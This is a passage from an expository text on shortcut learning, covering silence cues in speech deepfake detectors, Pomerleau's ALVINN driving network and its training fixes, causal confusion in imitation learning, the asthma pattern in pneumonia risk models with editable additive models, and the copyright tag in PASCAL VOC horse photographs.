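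Elabid and Arar measured the cue again with WavLM, a speech model pretrained on 960 hours of recordings. *Pretraining* means training on a large, broad dataset before adapting a model to a particular task. They left WavLM's weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its twelve layers. They tested every combination of trimmed and untrimmed recordings in training and testing.

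One classifier on the fourth layer had an error rate of 1.5% when trained and tested on untrimmed recordings, and 7.8% when only the test recordings were trimmed. After training on trimmed recordings, its error rate was 5.4% on untrimmed test recordings and 6.0% on trimmed ones. Training without the silence made the classifier much less dependent on it, but raised its error rate on the original benchmark.

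The researchers also tested the classifiers on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. Models that used only silence did no better than guessing on these recordings. Trimming silence from both the training and test recordings lowered the fourth-layer classifier's error rate from 18.3% to 15.1%. That improvement is within the statistical uncertainty, but 11 of the 24 set-ups that Elabid and Arar compared improved by more than the uncertainty. Most of the errors remained, so silence explains only a small part of the performance gap between the benchmark and In-the-Wild.

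Trimming silence also changed how the layers ranked. In one set-up, the first layer's error rate on the benchmark rose from 3.2% to 16.0%, and the layer fell to near the bottom. Researchers who rank layers by how well they reveal fakes may therefore be partly measuring how well each layer registers silence. The ranking also depends on the trimming threshold. On the benchmark, the fifth layer was best at 40 decibels and the sixth at 15. A stricter threshold removes more silence but may also cut quiet speech.

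### What large speech models keep

Some large speech recognisers still use the first steps of the classical pipeline. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, cuts sound into 25-millisecond frames and computes the logarithm of the power in 80 mel bands, or 128 in a later version. It omits the cosine step, mean subtraction and RASTA. The cosine step suited older statistical recognisers, which worked best with a few largely uncorrelated numbers per frame, but a neural network can use the band values directly.

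Without mean subtraction, the constant added by the microphone stays in Whisper's input, and the network has to learn from varied recordings to ignore it. In the patent they filed in 1991, Hermansky and colleagues accepted that training on many speakers and environments could compensate for sensitive features, but called it "expensive and seldom exhaustive". OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio, which weakens that objection.

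WavLM, which developers adapt to recognition and other tasks, drops the mel bands and the logarithm as well. It applies learned filters to the sound wave, then normalizes each filter's output by its mean and variance over the whole recording. This works much like mean subtraction, because dividing by the spread cancels a microphone's constant factor, as it cancels doubled contrast in a photograph.

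The adjustment is also sensitive to silence, like the average in the four-frame example. Developers often pad short recordings with zeros to process several at once, and the zeros are included in the mean and variance. Elabid and Arar found that padding to four seconds changed the fourth layer's output by 31% of its average size for untrimmed recordings and 44% for trimmed ones. The padding had a small effect on detection errors, increasing them in some cases and reducing them in others.

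## The ALVINN driving network: a ditch, a smear and a balanced training set

Speech engineers could start from the spectrum, a hand-engineered feature that is useful for nearly any recording. Dean Pomerleau, who built a driving network at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990, saw no equivalent for pictures of roads. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992), he argued that edge filters take too much computing and discard too much information, and that the useful parts of a picture differ from road to road, such as painted lines on a highway or two wheel ruts on a dirt track. He therefore gave the network almost raw pictures and let training determine the features. Some of these features were shortcuts, and he dealt with them mainly by changing the training data.

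His system, ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), steered a converted Chevrolet van. Its input was a camera picture reduced to 30 by 32 pixels. All 960 pixels fed into each of four hidden units, which computed a weighted sum and squashed it into a number between −1 and 1. The hidden units fed into 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network had about 4,000 weights. It was trained to produce a hill of activity centred on the correct direction, and the van steered towards the middle of the hill.

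Pomerleau first trained ALVINN on 1,200 artificial road scenes, which took a computer six hours to draw. The network failed on real curves sharper than the drawn ones. He switched to *imitation learning*, training a system to copy an expert's actions. A person drove the van for about four minutes while the network trained on the camera pictures, with the driver's steering direction as the label.

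### Brightness and shadows

Two handwritten steps remained. The program set the darkest 5% of pixels in each picture to −1 and the brightest 5% to 1, and scaled the others in between. Adding a constant to every pixel, or doubling every pixel, therefore did not change the network's input. This would have removed the brightness cue in the tank story.

The other step dealt with shadows. A colour camera measures red (R), green (G) and blue (B) light at each pixel, and Pomerleau combined them into one value:

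p = B/255 + B/(R + G + B)

In a shadow, the first term falls because there is less light. The second term rises because most of the remaining light comes from the blue sky. For example, a grey road might have red, green and blue values of 150, 150, 150 in sunlight and 60, 65, 100 in shadow. The average halves from 150 to 75, but p only falls from 0.92 to 0.84, because the first term drops from 0.59 to 0.39 while the second rises from 0.33 to 0.44.

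Pomerleau also trained a larger network on the three raw colours. It learned to weight blue positively and red and green negatively, which is close to his rule. Training took six times as long, so the main benefit of the hand-engineered feature in this case was faster training.

The feature also had a drawback in snow. Paved roads are usually bluer than grass or soil, so they looked bright in the processed picture, but in snow they looked darker than their surroundings. A network trained only with or only without snow could not drive in the other condition. Pomerleau got a single network to handle both by training it on pictures from both.

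### The ditch

In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes training ALVINN on a dirt road that was hard to distinguish from the surrounding ground but had a clear ditch on its right side. The network learned easily and drove well in the same direction. When it drove the other way, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

He found the reason by inspecting this version's five hidden units. Each unit has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be printed as a picture, with positive weights light and negative ones dark. In networks trained on single-lane paved roads, a typical picture shows a light, road-shaped area on the left, and the unit has positive weights to the outputs for left turns, so it steers the van towards a road on the left. On the dirt road, where the surface hardly differed from its surroundings, the network had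 only weak detectors for the road and relied heavily on the ditch.

The ditch was a good guide as long as it was on the right. If the van drifted to the right, the ditch moved towards the middle of the picture, and the driver steered left. On the way back, the ditch was on the left, and the weak road detectors kept the van on the road but could not hold it steady. A network trained on a paved bicycle path without such a cue could drive the path in the opposite direction at up to 10 miles per hour.

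Pomerleau gives only general advice for fixing the ditch problem, which is to expose the network to enough variety in training, and he gives no figures for a retrained network. Driving the road in both directions would have supplied this variety, as would adding a mirror image of each picture with left and right steering swapped. But mirror images would be wrong for a two-lane street, where the van has to keep to the right.

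Looking at the weights does not always reveal a fault. Pomerleau trained one network on a road with only straight stretches and right turns, and its weights looked normal. He then showed it roads at many positions and angles, and multiplied each hidden unit's response by its weight to the correct steering output, to measure how much the unit helped to produce the right answer. The totals showed that the network suppressed the correct output whenever the road called for a left turn. This method, which he called sensitivity analysis, finds only faults related to whatever the tester varies, so it would reveal a dependence on a ditch only if the tester varied the ditch.

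### Shifted pictures

A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to return to it. Pomerleau considered having the driver swerve on purpose, but someone would have had to switch off the training every time the van headed off the road, and swerving in traffic is dangerous. He instead used data augmentation, in which the program made 14 copies of each camera picture, showing the road as if the van were up to 0.6 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees.

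To make a copy, the program treats the ground as flat. For each pixel of the new picture, it calculates which point on the ground a camera in the new position would see there, then copies the value of the pixel that shows that point in the original picture. A given displacement always pairs the same pixels, so the program can work out the pairs in advance. A shift of 0.6 metres moves the road by about a third of the picture's width at the bottom edge, where the ground is closest, and by much less near the horizon.

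The copies also need new labels, because a van that is too far right should steer left. Pomerleau assumed that the driver was heading for a point on the road a distance l ahead, and calculated the arc that would take the displaced van to the same point. If the driver's arc has radius r_p, the point lies to one side of the straight line ahead by

d_p = r_p − √(r_p² − l²)

For a van displaced by s and turned by an angle θ, the sideways distance to the point becomes

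d = cos θ · (d_p + s + l·tan θ)

and the arc that reaches it has the radius

r = (l² + d²) / (2d)

Pomerleau set l to the distance the van covers in two to three seconds, which is 5 metres at about 5 miles per hour. Suppose the driver is going straight, so that d_p = 0. If a copy is shifted by 0.5 metres but not rotated, d = 0.5 and r = (25 + 0.25)/1, or about 25 metres. If the van also points 3 degrees further away from the target, d rises to 0.76 and the radius falls to 17 metres. The network's sharpest turn usually had a radius of 20 metres, so the program would reject this copy and try another displacement. At highway speed, with l at 45 metres, a shift of 0.5 metres requires a very gentle arc with a radius of about 2,000 metres.

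### The smear

A displaced camera also sees a strip of ground that the real camera did not, so the program had to fill in the missing pixels. At first, it gave each one the value of the nearest ground point visible in the original image. When the simulated van was to the right of the real one, this stretched the painted line on the right of the road sideways into a smear.

The length of the smear predicted the label, because a larger displacement leaves a wider strip to fill and also requires the van to steer back more sharply. The network learned to use the smear, then drove poorly on its own because real camera pictures have no smears. Pomerleau had added the copies to teach the network to recover from mistakes, but the way he made them created a new shortcut. Testing on held-out copies would not have exposed the shortcut, because they would have contained smears too.

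To fix this, he changed the program to take each replacement from the nearest visible point along a line parallel to the van's heading. Lane markings and road edges mostly run this way, so the painted line continued into the missing strip as it would on a real road.

Pomerleau trained one network with each filling method on the same two-lane road pictures, then compared their steering with the driver's on 100 other real pictures. The average error was 3.5 output units with the smears and 2.2 without them, a reduction of 37%. Only the filling method differed, so the comparison is a good measure of how much error the smears added. It does not measure how well the networks recover from mistakes, because all the test pictures were taken during careful driving.

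The flat-ground assumption caused a similar distortion when Pomerleau replaced the camera with a laser scanner. Trees in the shifted pictures leaned over because the program moved their bases further than their tops. The scanner measures the distance to each point, so he used these distances to shift every part of a tree by about the same amount.

### A right turn at the end of training

Because the network trained while the person was driving, its most recent examples all came from the same stretch of road. After a long right turn, it tended to steer right, because it had learned that steering right was more common than it would be later. This is not a shortcut in the strict sense, since the network was not relying on any cue in the picture. But as with the bank's microphones, an accident of data collection had affected what the model learned.

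Pomerleau solved this by keeping a buffer of 200 training examples and choosing carefully which ones to discard. Each new picture and its 14 copies replaced 15 old examples, and the network then trained once on the whole buffer. Discarding the oldest examples first would let examples from a long turn fill the buffer, and discarding at random would only slow this down. He also tried discarding the examples on which the network made the smallest errors, but this kept the driver's mistakes in the buffer, because the network's errors on them stayed large.

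He settled on discarding the example whose removal would bring the buffer's average steering direction closest to straight ahead. If the buffer held too many right turns, a new left turn would replace one of them. The rule depends on left and right turns being equally common in the long run, so it would be wrong for a vehicle that only drives around a circuit in one direction.

In *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau compares three networks trained on a 150-metre stretch of the bicycle path that ended in a long right turn. Each then drove another 100 metres at 4 miles per hour. The network trained only on the latest camera pictures soon drove off the right side of the path. The network trained with the shifted copies stayed on the path but drove an average of 28.9 centimetres to the right of the centre, with a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. Adding the buffer reduced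 the average offset to 2.7 centimetres and the standard deviation to 14.8.

All three networks trained on the same number of pictures, and the two better ones had fewer real pictures than the first, so the improvement came from the mix of examples rather than the amount. In a separate test with fewer leaves on the path, the network's average offset was 1.6 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7.2 centimetres, compared with 4.0 and 5.5 centimetres for the human driver. These results come from one short path, but they suggest that the balanced buffer had removed most of the bias.

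### Grass, guardrails and passing cars

The shifted copies could not include anything that wasn't on the road during training. Pomerleau notes in *Progress in Neural Network-based Vision for Autonomous Robot Driving* (1992) that the network might see hardly any passing cars during a four-minute training run. His thesis examines this problem on a four-lane divided highway, where he trained the network on less than two miles of road.

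Throughout those two miles, the grass strip between the carriageways appeared as a dark triangle in the upper left corner of the picture. The triangle was larger when the van was further left, so its size predicted the steering direction. The network's weights were large in the upper corners and small in most of the rest of the picture.

Pomerleau tested the network on 180 highway pictures, 32 of which had a guardrail on the left. A guardrail looks bright where the grass was dark. The average steering error on these 32 pictures was more than twice that on the whole set.

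He first tried adding random noise to every pixel independently, a standard way of making networks less dependent on details of their training examples. The networks trained this way did worse, especially on the guardrail pictures. The noise hid the thin lane markings but not the large patch of grass, so the networks relied on the grass even more.

He then wrote a program to add *structured noise*, his term for patches that imitate objects appearing, disappearing or changing colour. Each time the network trained on a picture, the program had a three in four chance of altering it first. It picked a starting pixel, usually near one of the upper corners. If that pixel belonged to a uniform patch about the size of an object, the program changed the brightness of the whole patch, so dark grass could become as bright as a guardrail. Otherwise, it added a new patch.

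To shape a new patch, the program chose one hidden unit at random and grew the patch outwards from the starting pixel, preferring nearby pixels whose weights to that unit were similar to the starting pixel's. The network's weights already followed the lines of the road, so the patches tended to point towards the horizon, as cars and barriers do. They also had a large effect on the hidden unit for their size, because all their pixels pushed it in the same direction. Pomerleau therefore did not need to list every object the van might meet, although he did have to decide that the upper corners were unreliable.

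A network trained with structured noise steered about as well on the guardrail pictures as on the whole test set. Its weights in the upper corners were small, and it mainly detected the line on the left of its lane.

The difference was also clear on the road. The network trained without noise drove for about four miles, sometimes swerving slightly towards or away from other cars. At a bridge where a concrete barrier replaced the grass, it swerved so sharply that the safety driver had to take over. The network trained with noise crossed the same bridge and drove 21.2 miles before a change in the road's width confused it. Fourteen cars passed the van on the way without affecting its steering. This was the network's best run, and two others ended after slightly more than ten miles. The story that ALVINN failed at a bridge because it steered by the grass has a first-hand source, unlike the tank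 story. The test on pictures is better evidence for the method, though, because it gave every network the same images.

Pomerleau doubted that longer training would have done as much. Grass is usually a good guide to steering, and bridges are rare, so a network can reduce its total error by using the grass everywhere and accepting a large error on bridges. Giving those exceptions more weight would help, but it would also give more weight to the moments when the driver steered badly through inattention.

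Other researchers at Carnegie Mellon, O'Sullivan, Langford and colleagues, later proposed *FeatureBoost*, which does not require anyone to model passing cars. It trains a series of models on the same data. After training each one, it scrambles the inputs one at a time to measure how much the model relies on each. It then tends to remove the inputs that mattered most before training the next model, which has to use others. The final answer is a weighted vote of the models, which can still be right when one group of inputs fails. The method made several kinds of model less sensitive to corrupted inputs, but the researchers tested it on voting records, medical data and an artificial problem, not on driving.

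### Brake lights and past motion

ALVINN received one picture at a time, with no record of its earlier steering. A driving system that also receives information about the recent past can learn to repeat whatever the driver was just doing. De Haan and colleagues called this error "causal misidentification" in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), though "causal confusion" is now the more common name.

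The usual example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Suppose the camera records both the road and the light. A pedestrian steps out, and the driver brakes for two seconds. The light comes on one frame after the driver starts braking and goes off one frame after the driver stops. At 30 frames per second, the driver brakes in 60 frames, and the light is on in 59 of them. A system that brakes exactly when the light is on would differ from the driver in only two frames, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. In a one-minute recording of 1,800 frames, it would match the driver 99.9% of the time.

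On the road, the same system would never begin to brake, because it brakes only after the dashboard light comes on, and the light comes on only after braking has started. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that more data can make imitation worse. If the dashboard were out of the camera's view, the system would have to learn to respond to the pedestrian.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes whatever made the driver brake, such as a pedestrian, as a hidden *confounder*, a common cause of the braking and the light that makes one a good predictor of the other. Grass and the label "cow" appear together because of where cows live, and the classifier's answer does not change the grass. But a driving system's actions determine what it sees next, so a mistake can sustain itself.

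Covering the dashboard would hide the light, but the network could get the same information from the car's past movement, since a car that has been slowing down for the last half-second is probably still braking. Engineers may not want to remove this input altogether, because it also shows how fast the car is going. *ChauffeurNet* (2018), a network that learned to drive from expert demonstrations, was trained with past-motion dropout, a compromise that hides the car's past movement in some of the training examples. Like Pomerleau's structured noise, it makes a convenient cue unavailable often enough that the network has to learn something else.

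ChauffeurNet's designers also changed the training objective. They penalized the network for departing from what the expert driver did, and separately for causing a collision or leaving the road. For a random subset of examples, they switched off the imitation penalties, so the network was penalized only for collisions and leaving the road. This produced better driving than lowering the weight of the imitation penalties in every example.

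De Haan and colleagues found signs of causal confusion in realistic imitation tasks, but tested their remedy only in simpler, artificial versions. The problem remains a standard example in recent theory. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the brake light to explain how an imitator can learn to continue an action merely because it was already doing it. Neither this work nor the 2025 paper on confounding tests a current driving model for this problem. A direct test would put a pedestrian in front of a car that has not yet begun to brake, and then show the model a clear road after it has been braking. A model that relies on its past motion would brake too late in the first case and for too long in the second.

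## Pneumonia risk: asthma as a sign of safety

Hospital records show how patients fared after treatment, so a model trained on them can classify patients as not needing treatment when good treatment is the reason they did well. In the 1990s, a research project based at the University of Pittsburgh tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. In its data, patients with asthma died less often than others. Their low death rate was the result of how doctors had responded to them, probably by sending them to intensive care, just as the brake light in the driving example came on because the driver had braked.

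### The project and its data

The project's goal was to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*). Doctors would send low-risk patients home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. In 1994, treating a pneumonia patient in the United States cost about $7,500 in hospital and at most about $420 at home.

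In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. The models used a table of 46 findings per patient, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. Later networks look for pneumonia in X-ray images instead.

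Every patient in this table had been treated in hospital. To use the models for decisions about home treatment, the researchers had to assume that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Both papers state this assumption. It fails for any group whose risk is low because of hospital care.

### The rule and its cause

One of the methods was a program that learned if-then rules, such as "if the patient is under 23 and has a blood oxygen level above 47.5, the risk is low". On one of the project's datasets, it also learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes this rule. Rich Caruana had worked on the original project, but the 1997 paper lists asthma only as an input and doesn't report the rule. The 2015 team, however, found the pattern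 again when they trained a new kind of model on the same 14,199 records.

Caruana and colleagues explain that patients with asthma who developed pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. They give no figures for how many went to intensive care, or for how patients with asthma fared without it. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Caruana co-wrote, presents this only as a suspicion. The explanation is still far more plausible than the idea that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia.

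Suppose that 6% of patients with asthma die when they receive intensive care, 20% would die at home, and 11% of all other patients die. A model trained on the hospitals' records would correctly predict a 6% risk of death for patients with asthma. An in-distribution test would confirm the prediction, as would a new sample of any size from the same hospitals, because their doctors would still be sending these patients to intensive care. The prediction would become wrong only if the treatment changed, for example if doctors relied on it to send these patients home.

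The correlation is therefore real, but it is misleading for the decision the model was meant to support. Researchers can test a cow classifier on pictures of cows on a beach, but the equivalent test here would be to send patients with asthma home and count how many die. Cooper and colleagues note that the ideal data would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but that such a trial would be unethical.

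### Choosing the less accurate model

The 1997 comparison gave little reason to prefer a neural network. For each model, the researchers picked the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them had died. When they picked about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those had died, with every model. When they picked between 10% and 60%, the models' error rates differed by no more than one percentage point. The network did not differ significantly from logistic regression, which adds up weighted findings and converts the sum into a probability. Cooper and colleagues estimated that a study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to detect the small differences between logistic regression and the other methods.

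The network's advantage seemed clearer on a second dataset. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of 2,287 patients from Pittsburgh, Boston and Halifax, some of them treated at home. The models predicted whether a patient would die, develop severe complications or need intensive care for reasons such as respiratory failure. The researchers trained them on 1,601 patients and tested them on 686, of whom 79 had one of these outcomes.

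They compared the models by AUC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false ones. AUC is the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with a bad outcome than to a randomly chosen patient without one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression scored 0.774.

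This gap probably overstates how much accuracy the project gave up, though Caruana and colleagues cite it as the measure of that loss. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on only 1,200 of the same patients, and the 2005 paper suggests that the regression's variable selection may have caused the drop from that score. The rule learner scored 0.851 and a simple probability model 0.854, neither significantly worse than the network.

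According to Caruana and colleagues, the researchers nevertheless judged the neural networks too risky to try on patients and chose logistic regression. If the rule learner had found the asthma pattern, the networks had surely found it too. The researchers knew they could fix this by retraining the network without the asthma patients, removing asthma from its inputs, or relabeling those patients as having died. They were more worried about patterns they couldn't see. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk and recommend sending them home.

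Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight, which anyone could set to zero or make positive. The researchers gave up a small and uncertain gain in accuracy so that they could look for further mistakes. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) describes a hypothetical model that was trained on a million patients and has an AUC of 0.95. He says it isn't safe to use until a human expert has been able to understand and edit it.

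### A model made of graphs

Caruana and colleagues wanted a model as easy to inspect as logistic regression but more accurate. They used a *generalized additive model* with pairwise terms, which predicts the probability of death p from

ln(p/(1−p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the log odds of dying. On the right, β₀ is a baseline that applies to everyone. Each fⱼ converts one finding, such as age, into a score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of findings. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) calls the single-finding functions *shape functions*. In logistic regression, each one is a straight line. Here the training program builds them from many small decision trees, so they can rise, level off or fall anywhere.

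The program first fits the single terms, then ranks all pairs of findings by how well they explain the remaining errors. For the pneumonia data it kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. It repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients, and the error bars on each curve show how much the results varied.

A single term appears as a graph, with the finding on the horizontal axis and the score on the vertical axis. A pair appears as a heat map, with colour showing the score. The map for age and cancer, for instance, shows the highest risk for the youngest cancer patients, possibly because they have had cancer since childhood. The model only adds these scores together, so the graphs and heat maps represent the whole model exactly.

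The model with pairs had an AUC of 0.857 on the 4,352 test patients, and the one without them had 0.854. Logistic regression scored 0.843, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, scored 0.846. The 2015 comparison doesn't include a new neural network, but Caruana wrote in the abstract for a 2017 AAAS talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that the new model was as accurate as the best networks from the original project.

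Part of the gain came from dropping some hand-engineered features. For the original logistic regression, medical experts had divided measurements into ranges, such as ten age groups from 18–39 to 89 and over. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The ranges lost some useful detail, and they did not change how asthma was recorded, since it was already a yes-or-no column.

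### Editing the asthma term

A doctor can remove the asthma term by setting its score to zero, or change it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Because the training program shifts every term to average zero over the training patients, removing one has little effect on the average prediction.

For a 40-year-old with asthma, the model in the 2015 paper starts from a baseline of −2.197, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death, and adds −0.27 for being under 50. *GAM Changer* (2021), which describes a tool for editing these models, gives the contribution of asthma as −0.2. Suppose the patient's other terms add up to −1.35, and a doctor changes the asthma score to +0.3.

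| Term | Original | Asthma removed | Asthma redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.197 | −2.197 | −2.197 |
| Age 40 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.20 | 0 | +0.30 |
| All other terms | −1.35 | −1.35 | −1.35 |
| Total score | −4.017 | −3.817 | −3.517 |
| Risk of death | 1.8% | 2.2% | 2.9% |

The last row is calculated as p = 1/(1 + exp(−score)). If the hospital sends patients home when their predicted risk is below 2%, this patient would be sent home under the original model and recommended for admission under both edited versions. Removing the asthma term multiplies the predicted odds of death by exp(0.2), or about 1.22, for every patient with asthma, but it changes the decision only for those just below the threshold.

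The doctor cannot tell from the data which of the two edits is better. A value of zero treats asthma as neutral, which Wang and colleagues call a conservative choice because the true effect without special care may well be harmful. The doctor would have to base any positive value on medical knowledge. Test accuracy cannot guide the choice either, because the test patients with asthma received the same special care as the training patients. The edited model may therefore score worse on them even if it makes safer decisions.

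### What the other graphs showed

As the project had suspected, there were other such patterns. In the additive model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since people with these conditions may seek help sooner and receive more aggressive treatment. They recommended investigating both terms before removing or editing them.

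Other graphs showed how the hospitals had recorded their data. The records used zero both for a normal value and for one nobody had measured. For heart rate, 91% of patients had a zero, and no one had a recorded value between 40 and 120. Patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a test related to kidney function, had a lower predicted risk, presumably because doctors did not order the test for people who looked healthy. This cue also depends on what doctors do, so it would fail if a hospital began testing everyone.

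The graph of risk by age had small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first reflected retirement and a change of health insurance, and whether the second arose because doctors treated patients over 85 differently. Risk appeared to fall after 100, but so few patients were that old that the drop could be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues edited the pneumonia model with a physician, using a program that lets people reshape its graphs. They removed the asthma effect, smoothed the jump at age 86, and raised the predicted risk for the oldest patients to match that of slightly younger ones. The last edit lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in their sample, and the model now classed two who had survived as likely to die.

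The same team found a possible treatment effect in a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, trained on data from 26,564 children. The predicted risk dipped slightly at body temperatures between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that doctors had been waiting to see whether fever-reducing drugs worked, and that sepsis treatment therefore began too late to count in the data. Worried that the dip would make sick children look healthier than they were, the physician flattened it.

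### Deleting the column and retraining

A hospital could also delete the asthma column and train a new model, but other columns, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, would still carry some of the same information. The names of women's colleges similarly indicated applicants' gender in Amazon's hiring data.

Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and 80% of patients with asthma wheeze, compared with 10% of those without it. Out of 1,000 patients, 80 with asthma and 90 without it would wheeze, so 47% of the wheezing patients have asthma. Among the 830 who don't wheeze, only 20 have it, or 2.4%. Suppose also that wheezing has no effect of its own and that asthma has a score of −0.2. A model without the asthma column would give wheezing patients the average asthma score for their group, about 0.47 × −0.2 = −0.094, and the others about −0.005.

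Wheezing now appears to lower the risk by about 0.09. Most patients with asthma still get nearly half of the false reduction in predicted risk, and so do 90 patients without asthma, who never had the special treatment. The deletion has moved the shortcut to a column where a doctor is less likely to recognise it.

Editing the term after training avoids this, because the other terms stay unchanged. Caruana and colleagues point out that the remaining graphs would change if someone added or removed features and retrained the model. It is therefore better to keep asthma in the training data, so that its own term can absorb the effect, and remove that term afterwards. This works only to the extent that training has kept the treatment effect in the asthma term. If the wheezing or lung-disease term has absorbed part of it, setting the asthma term to zero leaves that part in place, so an editor also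 has to check the related graphs.

Building medical knowledge into the training can cause a similar problem. In *ParamBoost*, Salvadé and Hillel (2026) describe an additive model that users can force to obey rules, such as never letting a curve fall. A rule that asthma may not lower the predicted risk would leave asthma's score at zero during training, and wheezing could then take over the effect, as it does when the asthma column is missing. Salvadé and Hillel report better accuracy than other additive models, but only for the version without such constraints. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) instead changes the curves after training. It predicts lateral spread, the sideways movement of ground in an earthquake, and adjusts only the curves of features whose physical effect is well understood.

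### Edits that remove a true effect

An edit can also remove a real pattern. Caruana's and Wang's teams both acknowledge that people who live past 100 may have genes that help them survive pneumonia, in which case the drop in their predicted risk was correct. A hospital that wants to forecast deaths under its present treatment policy should keep the asthma term, because its patients with asthma will continue to receive intensive care.

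Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try their editing program on a model of loan repayment, and the participants disagreed about what to change. The model predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five participants thought this made sense, since people without debt may have no experience with loans. Two of those five removed the pattern anyway, one because they thought applicants shouldn't be penalized for having no debt. Another participant preferred to retrain a model until it learned the expected patterns, which seemed more objective to them than changing it by hand. But choosing among retrained models by how their curves look also relies on the editor's expectations, and it leaves no record of what changed. The editing program records every edit and shows which patients each edit affects.

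Such edits also require graphs that people can understand. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pairwise terms in these models are often too irregular for anyone to meaningfully check them against medical or other expert knowledge. He restricts each pairwise term to a smooth function with a single peak. On six standard datasets, the restricted model was about as accurate as additive models without pairwise terms and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted ones. Models with many terms are also hard to understand. The 2015 team's model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000, so they examined it through the few that mattered most for individual patients.

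A more direct remedy would be to predict each patient's outcome separately for home and hospital treatment. Cooper and colleagues planned this in 1997 for the dataset that included both kinds of treatment. But if doctors almost always admit patients with asthma, that dataset contains hardly any who stayed at home, and the model has to extrapolate from other patients. Of the 394 test patients whom the 2005 network would have assigned to home treatment, 132 had been in hospital, and the researchers again had to assume that they would have fared equally well at home.

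Researchers can ethically randomise access to the model. In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed giving its predictions to some doctors and not to others, then comparing how their patients fared. The 2005 paper cites such a trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which doctors who could see a model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming their patients. The trial did not test the neural network, and the doctors still made the final decision, so they could admit a patient with asthma whatever the model predicted.

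## Horse photographs with a copyright tag

Caruana's team could find and edit the asthma effect because it had its own named term in the model. Image classifiers work with thousands of unnamed numbers, so a shortcut can stay hidden much longer. This happened with PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. Its labels come from 20 classes, such as "boat", "sheep" and "horse". About a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag at the bottom or bottom left, because they came from the same online collection of horse pictures.

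In *Analyzing Classifiers* (2016), Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues found that one classifier used the copyright tag to recognise horses. It applied a linear rule to hand-engineered features called Fisher vectors. The researchers compared it with a deep neural network by average precision. To compute this for a class, a program ranks the test pictures by their score for that class. At each correct picture, it calculates the share of correct pictures among those ranked so far, and then it averages these shares.

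| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% |
| Sheep | 49.6% | 74.0% |
| Average of all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The network performed much better than the Fisher vector classifier overall, but the two were almost equal on horses. The Fisher vector classifier's problem with horses did not show in these figures, because the copyright tag was as common in the test pictures as in the training pictures.

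### Cutting out the tag and pasting it in

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) removed the copyright tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the classifier correctly labelled as not a horse. When they added the tag, the classifier labelled the picture as a horse. Removing the tag from a horse picture hardly changed the neural network's output.

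These edits show that the tag could decide the answer, but they cover only a few pictures. The researchers also divided the horse photographs in the test set into those with and without the tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses, while the network found about the same share of both, so the tagged pictures were probably not just easier to classify.

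The 2019 paper's claim that the classifier relied mainly on the tag is too strong for the horse class as a whole, because four-fifths of the horse photographs had no tag and the classifier still ranked most horses well. Many of the untagged photographs came from riding competitions, and the classifier used the hurdles as a cue. Measuring how much the tag contributed to the 80.5% average precision would require removing it from every test picture and calculating the precision again.

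### What the descriptors ignore

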